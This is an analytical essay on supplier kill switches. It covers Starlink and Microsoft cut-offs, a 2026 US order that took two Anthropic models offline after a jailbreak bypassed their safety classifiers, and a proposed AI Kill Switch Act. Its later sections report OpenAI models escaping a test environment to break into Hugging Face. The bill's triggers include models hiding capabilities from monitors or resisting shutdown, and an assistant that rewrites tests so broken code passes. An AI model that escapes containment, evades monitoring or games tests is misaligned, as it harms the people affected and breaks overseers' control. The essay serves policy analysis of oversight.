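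Keeping a lock secret doesn't help much, even when the lock has a legitimate purpose. The thieves in Melitopol apparently learned about the lock only after hauling the harvesters to Chechnya, so it could not have deterred them. Apple advertises its phone lock, which gives thieves a reason not to steal iPhones. A manufacturer can announce that a lock exists and what triggers it without revealing how to defeat it.

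The Newag trains are also an exception to the usual rule that a supplier needs a remote connection to disable software on a customer's premises. A trigger already in the software needs no connection, so a customer who has cut off all outside access may still be exposed. The same could be true of a closed AI model on a customer's own network. A trigger would be harder to find in a model than in a train, because researchers can't read a model's weights the way Dragon Sector read the train software.

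## Starlink and Microsoft: suppliers that can cut off foreign customers

The operators of the Newag trains had them in their own depots, so specialists could find the locks and open most of them. Customers of an online service can't do the same, because the service runs on the supplier's equipment. This makes Microsoft's cloud services and Starlink, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, the closest precedents for a hosted AI model. The table compares five cases in which foreign users lost access to one of these services.

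| Case | Who decided | Stated ground | Time to cut-off | Customer's recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian army, 2022 | Reportedly Musk | None made public | Apparently immediate | None reported |
| Scam compounds in Myanmar, 2025 | SpaceX | Usage policy | Unknown | None reported |
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Disputed | US sanctions | Within 14 weeks of the sanctions | A new email provider |
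| Nayara Energy, India, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions | Four days after the sanctions | Lawsuit in Delhi |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Terms of service | Seven weeks after a press report | A chance to give Microsoft more information |

### Starlink in Ukraine

In July 2025, Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022 (Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). Musk reportedly gave the order to a senior SpaceX engineer, who told colleagues, "We have to do this" (Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia*).

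Staff in California then deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Brovko, in *Reuters*, writes that this disrupted drones and artillery that relied on the satellite link, as well as a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav. Russian forces still retreated from the city of Kherson that November, but troops who escape an encirclement can fight elsewhere.

According to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*, Musk feared that Ukraine's advance would lead to nuclear escalation. Many governments shared that fear in 2022, but they had intelligence services to assess the risk, and voters or allies could hold them to account. Ukraine apparently had no chance to argue with Musk before its soldiers lost their connection. The evidence is limited because the outlets that carried the story relied on Reuters and its unnamed sources, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

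People often confuse this episode with an earlier dispute about Crimea. In his 2023 biography *Elon Musk*, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and SpaceX had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected the account, explaining that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea.

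The drones lost their connection in either version, but a supplier uses a kill switch only when it deactivates working terminals, not when it declines to extend its service. The Crimea case still shows a risk of relying on a foreign supplier, because the Ukrainians planned an attack without knowing where their coverage ended.

### Scam compounds in Myanmar

In October 2025 the news agency AFP revealed that the scam compounds that Thailand had tried to cut off had installed many Starlink receivers, according to eNCA's *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres*. On 20 October, Myanmar's state media announced a raid on one compound, where the authorities found 30 sets of Starlink equipment.

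SpaceX vice-president Lauren Dreyer said the next day that the company had "proactively identified and disabled over 2,500 Starlink Kits" near suspected scam centres. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* says it was unclear when SpaceX had done this. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the company acted before the press and the raid drew attention to the problem.

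Dreyer cited violations of SpaceX's usage policy and of local law. Starlink has no licence to operate in Myanmar, and the company can disable individual terminals by their identification numbers, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*. Disabling individual terminals is far more precise than cutting the power to a town. But SpaceX said only that the terminals were "in the vicinity" of the compounds, so some may have belonged to neighbours. Myanmar's army often shuts down the internet, so a satellite terminal may be a clinic's or a family's only connection. SpaceX did not say how an innocent owner could get service back.

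A month later, the US Department of Justice issued seizure warrants for Starlink terminals in scam compounds and indicated that SpaceX should disable them, according to Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?*. American law generally requires a judge to find probable cause before approving such a warrant. A court could therefore review the evidence for a cut-off even when the targets were criminals in a war zone on another continent.

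The Stimson Center, a research organization, judges that Starlink had done little in response to outside pressure, which by then included a US Senate inquiry. If so, this is a rare documented case of a company using its kill switch too late. The cutoff also didn't end the fraud. PBS quoted Jay Kritiya, who coordinates a network that helps trafficking victims, saying that a real crackdown would require arresting the leaders of the criminal syndicates and seizing their wealth.

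### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), because of the court's actions against the United States and Israel. American companies cannot legally provide technology services to a sanctioned person. Violators risk up to 20 years in prison, a fine of $1 million or both, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

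In May the Associated Press, citing ICC staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (quoted on the Nexa mailing list, 2025). Microsoft denied this, but its explanations varied.

At first Microsoft said that the ICC had moved Khan's email to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*. In June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had not ended or suspended its services to the court (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Smith's statement could be true even if Khan lost his account, because the customer was the court. In February 2026, a Microsoft vice-president, Hugh Milward, told British members of parliament that the decision had been the court's and "not Microsoft's" (Business and Trade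 Committee's *Oral evidence*, 2026).

Microsoft later apologized to the committee for an inaccuracy in this evidence and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft still maintains that it never stopped serving the ICC. But Krytyka Polityczna's *At America's mercy. What if Trump ordered us to turn off Gmail?* (2026) cites Dutch press reports that Microsoft explicitly suggested what the court should do about Khan, and that the whole court's email might otherwise have been at risk.

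If those reports are right, the two sides' accounts largely fit together. The ICC's administrators could have disabled the account themselves, as any organization can for its own staff, because they feared that Microsoft would otherwise cut off everyone. A supplier's ability to impose a broad shutdown can thus lead a customer to carry out a narrow one itself, and the supplier can truthfully say that it never used its kill switch.

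The United States extended its sanctions to the entire court on 9 October 2026 and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us" (Quell, *‘Piece by piece’*, 2026). But on the same day, the US Treasury licensed certain transactions involving telecommunications and enterprise software (Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026).

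The licence lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software and has no end date, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. This spared the court a sudden loss of its computer systems. But the Treasury can revoke such a licence, so the court's use of American software now depends on the government that imposed sanctions on it.

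### Nayara Energy

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services, had received no warning and could not reach its own data. It also pointed out that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off, so an American company had stopped serving an Indian one because of a European rule. Microsoft may have worried about liability in Europe, where it has subsidiaries and does a lot of business. It restored the services on 30 July, after eight days, as the case came before the court.

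The quick restoration suggests that sanctions law did not clearly require the cut-off. This looks like overcompliance, doing more than sanctions require to avoid any risk of breaking them. Overcompliance is rational for a supplier because a breach can bring heavy penalties, while losing one customer costs it little. Nayara's lawsuit may have changed that calculation, but Microsoft restored service so early that no court decided whether a supplier may stop a foreign customer's service on these grounds.

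### The Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store mass-surveillance recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September, the company told staff that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

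Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so the ministry could have known the rule in advance. The review found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft withdrew only specified services and kept providing others, such as protection against cyberattacks. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms.

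Microsoft's process was the most careful of any case in the table. But Microsoft wrote the rule, chose and paid the investigators, and made a decision that no independent body could overturn. The cut-off may have achieved little beyond ending Microsoft's involvement, since the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

The investigators looked only at Microsoft's business records, because the company had promised not to read its customers' content. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. A supplier that keeps this promise may miss serious misuse unless an outsider reveals it. Closer monitoring would catch more misuse, but it would give foreign governments another reason to distrust an American supplier. Microsoft has since added a way for employees to anonymously report concerns about how customers use its technology.

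### How customers protect themselves

Microsoft relies partly on contracts to reassure worried governments. Milward told the British committee that the company had made contractual commitments to support customers and was willing to defend government customers in US courts. Milward also argued that a company that willingly cut off its customers "would not have a business for very long". Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, was not reassured, because the US government has more power over Microsoft than any customer does. His objection is hard to answer, because a contract can discourage Microsoft from choosing to cut off a customer but can't authorize it to break American law. A lawsuit also helps only if service continues until the court rules, or if the customer can manage without it until then.

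Other defences reduce the supplier's technical control. Milward mentioned letting customers encrypt their own data, which stops others from reading it but doesn't keep the service running. Data centres in the customer's country don't prevent a cutoff either if the supplier can still disable accounts from abroad. Microsoft offers Azure Local, which can run certain workloads for a time without a connection to the company. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that Microsoft was letting European partners oversee its engineers' access to systems and offering AI tools that run on a customer's own hardware.

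The ICC announced in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. By September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). It had also paid staff months in advance in case sanctions disrupted the payroll.

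Office software was probably easier to replace than the systems that handle evidence. JusticeInfo reports that the prosecutor's office reviews evidence with software from an American company, Relativity, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract signed in 2022. The office stores its evidence in another American company's cloud service. Moving that evidence is difficult because prosecutors may have to prove in court that nobody altered it along the way.

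A European supplier may not be safe from American pressure either. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, stopped working for the ICC because it feared US sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). The EU could respond with its "blocking statute", which can forbid European companies to comply with another country's sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called this the "nuclear option". Using the statute would give a company like ProcoliX a legal reason to keep serving the court, but might also force it to choose between breaking European law and losing its American business.

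Running a service on one's own machines without an outside connection gives the strongest protection against a supplier cutoff. If Anthropic's statement in court that it has no "kill switch" for the Pentagon's systems is accurate, the Pentagon already has this protection. But a supplier that can't cut off an offline customer for political reasons also can't stop the model if it turns out to be dangerous, so the customer has to be able and willing to do that.

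## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Microsoft and SpaceX mostly cut off foreign customers on their own initiative or to comply with sanctions. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two new models, and the company ended up cutting off all American users of those models too. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

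### From launch to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

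A jailbreak is a method of bypassing such safeguards. Someone who bypassed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak that at least partly worked, and the government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's staff. US citizens and permanent residents could still legally use both models. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

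Some notice might have made a narrower cut-off possible. For example, American companies could have vouched for their employees or limited access to those who were citizens. The government eventually took a similar approach by exempting organizations it had approved.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The exemption covered a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

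Four days later Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models in a third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organizations, as it had been before the order.

Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government on a new classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

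Anthropic made four broader commitments.

1. It will give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
2. It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
4. It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

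Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes these promises as conditions of Fable 5's return, while Anthropic presents them partly as a continuation of earlier cooperation. They go well beyond fixing one jailbreak, since three of the four concern future models or the industry as a whole. A company whose main product is offline is in a weak position to refuse such requests.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

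Rozenshtein correctly guessed that the order was an "is informed" letter before it became public. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. The department had often used these letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

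Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against diverting American technology to foreign military intelligence. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick named China and Russia.

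The regulation covers military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela. But the order applied to every foreign national, so it restricted a Canadian lawyer as much as a Russian intelligence officer. The government could argue that a ban limited to certain countries would be easy to evade, because a Russian officer could open an account through a third country. But the law firm Mayer Brown knows of no earlier worldwide licence requirement based on military-intelligence grounds.

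A more basic objection is that using a hosted model may not be an export. Sending model weights abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense, but Fable 5's weights stay on the provider's servers. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred.

The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a user's question releases the model. BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Its rules also exclude object code (the machine-readable form of a program) from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

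That exclusion weakens one of the government's better arguments, which is that users may be able to extract some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. A foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But recovering source code from object code is also laborious but possible, and BIS does not treat sharing object code as a deemed export.

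Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That theory would justify restricting those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers, which is the factual question the two sides dispute. Lutnick's letter also imposed the licence requirement on the models rather than on particular answers.

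In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that current export controls don't cover remote access.

### What a court could review

These objections are strong, but Congress has left judges little power to act on them. The export control statute, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, with two exceptions. That act normally requires agencies to consult the public before making rules and lets people challenge agency decisions in court.

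In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) of the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that a company can still argue that the department acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. To win, the company must show, among other things, that the department plainly exceeded those powers and broke a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the law is not enough, and judges also defer to the government on national security. The court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and ruled against the Chinese textile company that had challenged its place on an export blacklist.

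That ruling would make two of the arguments against the Anthropic order harder to win. The argument that remote use is not a "release" relies largely on BIS's own regulations, and Katsas doubted that an agency exceeds its powers by breaking its own regulations. The textile company had also cited a pending bill as evidence that the department lacked the authority it claimed. Katsas replied that an unenacted bill creates no clear legal command, and a judge could say the same of the Remote Access Security Act. A constitutional claim might fare better, because the statute's exemption covers only the Administrative Procedure Act.

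Anthropic could also have appealed within the department. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules, a company has 45 days to ask the bureau's under secretary to reconsider. The rules list the decisions that companies cannot appeal, and "is informed" letters are not among them. The order remains in effect during an appeal unless the under secretary grants a stay, and there is no fixed deadline for a decision. Lutnick had signed this order, so the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, would have had to overrule his superior to grant an appeal.

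Instead, a customer called Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, filed a lawsuit in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). The department lifted the order a week later, so there was no lost access left for a judge to restore. Cases about short internet shutdowns in India and elsewhere had the same problem.

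### A serious bypass or a minor one

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for promoting Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation and then calling a jailbreak of it minor (New Kerala (2026)).

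Anthropic had given a very different account on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

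In a later account, published on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model it tested could do the same task, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 could also find all the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

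If these results are right, the order did not keep the demonstrated abilities from anyone. Foreign users could get them from GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict, or from Kimi, which an American export order could not take offline. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but Amazon and the government have the report and could repeat the tests.

The tests show that the examples in the report were not especially dangerous, but they don't fully answer the question officials faced on 12 June, because someone might have used the same technique to obtain something worse. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old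 and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That finding would be hard to reconcile with the department's order, which treated the old safeguards as too weak for any foreign user.

The claim that Amodei refused to cooperate is more plausible. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and Anthropic did not mention any such request in its statement of 12 June. Amodei may have refused because he thought the flaw was trivial. Anthropic argued that no company can prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing a model over each narrow one would stop new releases across the industry. Still, it blocked this technique within 18 days, though the fix made the model somewhat worse for programmers.

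### The charge of retaliation

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier that year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that the same jailbreak worked on GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI faced no similar controls.

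Sacks replied that the order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. Reece (2026), a software developer, answered that this might be true, but the mistrust on all sides must still have influenced such decisions.

The government's treatment of OpenAI later that month partly supports Sacks. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. But OpenAI agreed to hold back a model it had not yet released to the public, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that people were using. The quick settlement also suggests that the government wanted to fix the problem more than to do the company lasting damage.

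None of this rules out retaliation. The government has not published a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before it orders a model offline, so nobody outside the government can check whether it treated two companies alike.

Anthropic is now drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for scoring jailbreaks. The standard would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. A company that profits from keeping its models online should not have the final say on the scores, but the standard would at least give officials and companies specific criteria to debate.

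### Who lost access, and what they could use instead

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days. Most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online. A similar order against a model that companies had spent a year building into their products would probably do much more damage.

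Some customers still depended on the new models. Legion called Fable 5 "integral" to building and operating its platform. That is a strong claim about a model released two weeks before the lawsuit, but a small company might have planned a product around it. Axios reports that the loss also weakened the cyber defences of American allies, which depended on Mythos 5. That model is harder to replace because it was built for work that other models' safeguards tend to block. The exemptions of 26 June went to American organizations, so they did not solve this problem. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to widen access for its international partners.

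Rozenshtein warned that the ban on Anthropic's foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about. The exemption for foreign staff came two weeks into the order and covered only Mythos 5.

Five senators later argued that such interventions help China, because customers who can't rely on American models will choose Chinese ones. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the suspension, but this is weak evidence that customers switched, since many things can move a share price. Their better example of how safeguards can drive users away came from July, when OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model in its response because American models refused too many of its requests. Anthropic's stricter new classifier could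 cause the same problem for other defenders.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who would decide when to restore access, and by what criteria. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the order.

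Kessler answered some of these questions at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). After press reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks. But when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's job.

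Kessler also confirmed that there had been no interagency review. He said the law didn't require one because "is informed" letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be correct for the regulation on military intelligence, but his explanation doesn't cover the other ground, the provision on emerging technologies. The four House members had asked about that provision, which they said requires an interagency process and public notice.

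Kessler's answer about voluntary reviews may matter more for other companies. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When asked what would happen if a company declined, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. Companies are less free to decline a review if doing so can lead to an export ban.

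On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent senior officials nine more questions, which are printed in full in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). They asked what appeal process companies have, how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and what legal authority it relies on when it asks a company to change a model under threat of export controls. They requested a reply within 30 days. The offices they wrote to did not immediately respond to press questions, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (2026).

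### The order under the six questions

| Question | The June 2026 order | An earlier case for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act? | The Commerce Department claimed the authority; Anthropic had the capability | Vodafone, which carries out governments' orders on its own networks |
| On what trigger? | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no published threshold | India's undefined "public emergency" |
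| Who else is hit? | American users, and allies who used Mythos 5 for defence | Passengers on the platforms where BART cut mobile service |
| How long does it last? | 18 days, until the department lifted it | India's limit of 15 days for each order |
| Who reviews it? | The same department, and courts only for extreme errors | India's review committees of senior officials |
| Did it achieve its aim? | Anthropic blocked the technique, but other models had the same abilities | Thailand's power cuts, which scam centres got round with generators |

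Whether the order worked depends on its aim. If the government wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, the order worked quickly. Amodei had reportedly refused a polite request, and three weeks later the technique almost never succeeded. If the aim was to keep the abilities described in Amazon's report from Chinese and Russian military intelligence, the order probably achieved very little, because their officers could use other models. The order might have prevented a worse use of the same jailbreak, but nobody has published evidence of one.

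A narrower measure was technically possible. Fable 5 could already pass suspicious requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could have temporarily done this with every request to look for flaws in code and left the model available for everything else. That would have inconvenienced programmers for a few weeks, but translators and students would hardly have noticed. The department's export rules were poorly suited to ordering this, because they let the department require a licence for a model but not specify how the model should handle a particular kind of request.

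## Proposed laws for emergency AI shutdown

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export law to take two Anthropic models offline. Within six weeks, two members of Congress proposed a law specifically for emergency AI shutdowns. A California report recommended a state version in November.

### The incidents that prompted the proposals

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code for other developers. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

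On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the Hugging Face break-in and the June order, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". It also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The bill would require companies to be able to stop their own models, but it would also let the government order them to do so, which is much more contentious.

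Governor Gavin Newsom listed more incidents in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which commissioned the California report. They included apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to hack other companies. Some of these agents went undetected for months, and officials can't use an emergency power against an agent until someone notices it.

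Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted AI development paused.

### Companies and models under the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. It would apply to companies that meet three conditions.

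1. It operates a covered AI system, or a product that includes one.
2. It offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

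The revenue condition is badly drafted. If "such technology" means one particular model, the bill would not cover any new release. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. The sponsors presumably mean revenue from all of a company's large AI systems. Even then, a start-up that launched its first model in January 2027 could not be covered until 2028, however dangerous the model was.

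Open-weight models are another gap. A company that only publishes weights for download may not be offering a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Cloud companies that sell access to someone else's model are probably covered, which would help if the developer were slow to respond.

The Secretary could fix some of these problems without Congress. The bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, considering the burden on small businesses, the work's importance to national security and how companies release their weights. This flexibility is useful because the field changes quickly, but it also lets the department decide how many companies its own emergency power covers.

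### What companies would have to be able to do

Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would have 90 days to issue this rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies might have to comply before the standards are published.

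The bill gives broad power over accounts. The company or the Secretary may identify an account as a risk for something as ordinary as breaching the company's terms of service. After an incident, an emergency order may include any of the four actions, so the Secretary could name individual users to cut off. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should protect people who had nothing to do with it. But the bill gives suspended users no appeal, whereas California requires a judge's approval before officials cut off even one phone customer.

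The bill also lists milder steps, including slowing the model, disabling one capability, and moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Anthropic did something similar when it passed blocked requests from Fable 5 to an older model. The Secretary must consider requiring these steps but doesn't have to require them, and must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Lieu and Moran therefore overstate the bill in their announcement when they say developers would have to be able to throttle their systems.

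The bill does not require a company to show before an emergency that its switch works. The Secretary could investigate or demand documents, but the only mandatory check comes after an order, when the department must verify that the company complied.

### The trigger

The Secretary may issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of four kinds of "covered incident" has occurred.

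- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

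None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm, and the fourth could cover trivial behaviour. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a program, and it instead changes the tests so that the broken program passes. The assistant has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown over this, but the Secretary would still have the authority to order some response.

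In another respect, the trigger is too narrow, because the incident must already have happened. If officials learned that a terrorist group was using a model to plan an attack, and the model was following instructions, they might have to wait until people died. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the bill as empowering the government when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the words "credible risk" only in the passage on milder steps that the Secretary must consider, and the clause on emergency orders doesn't mention risk.

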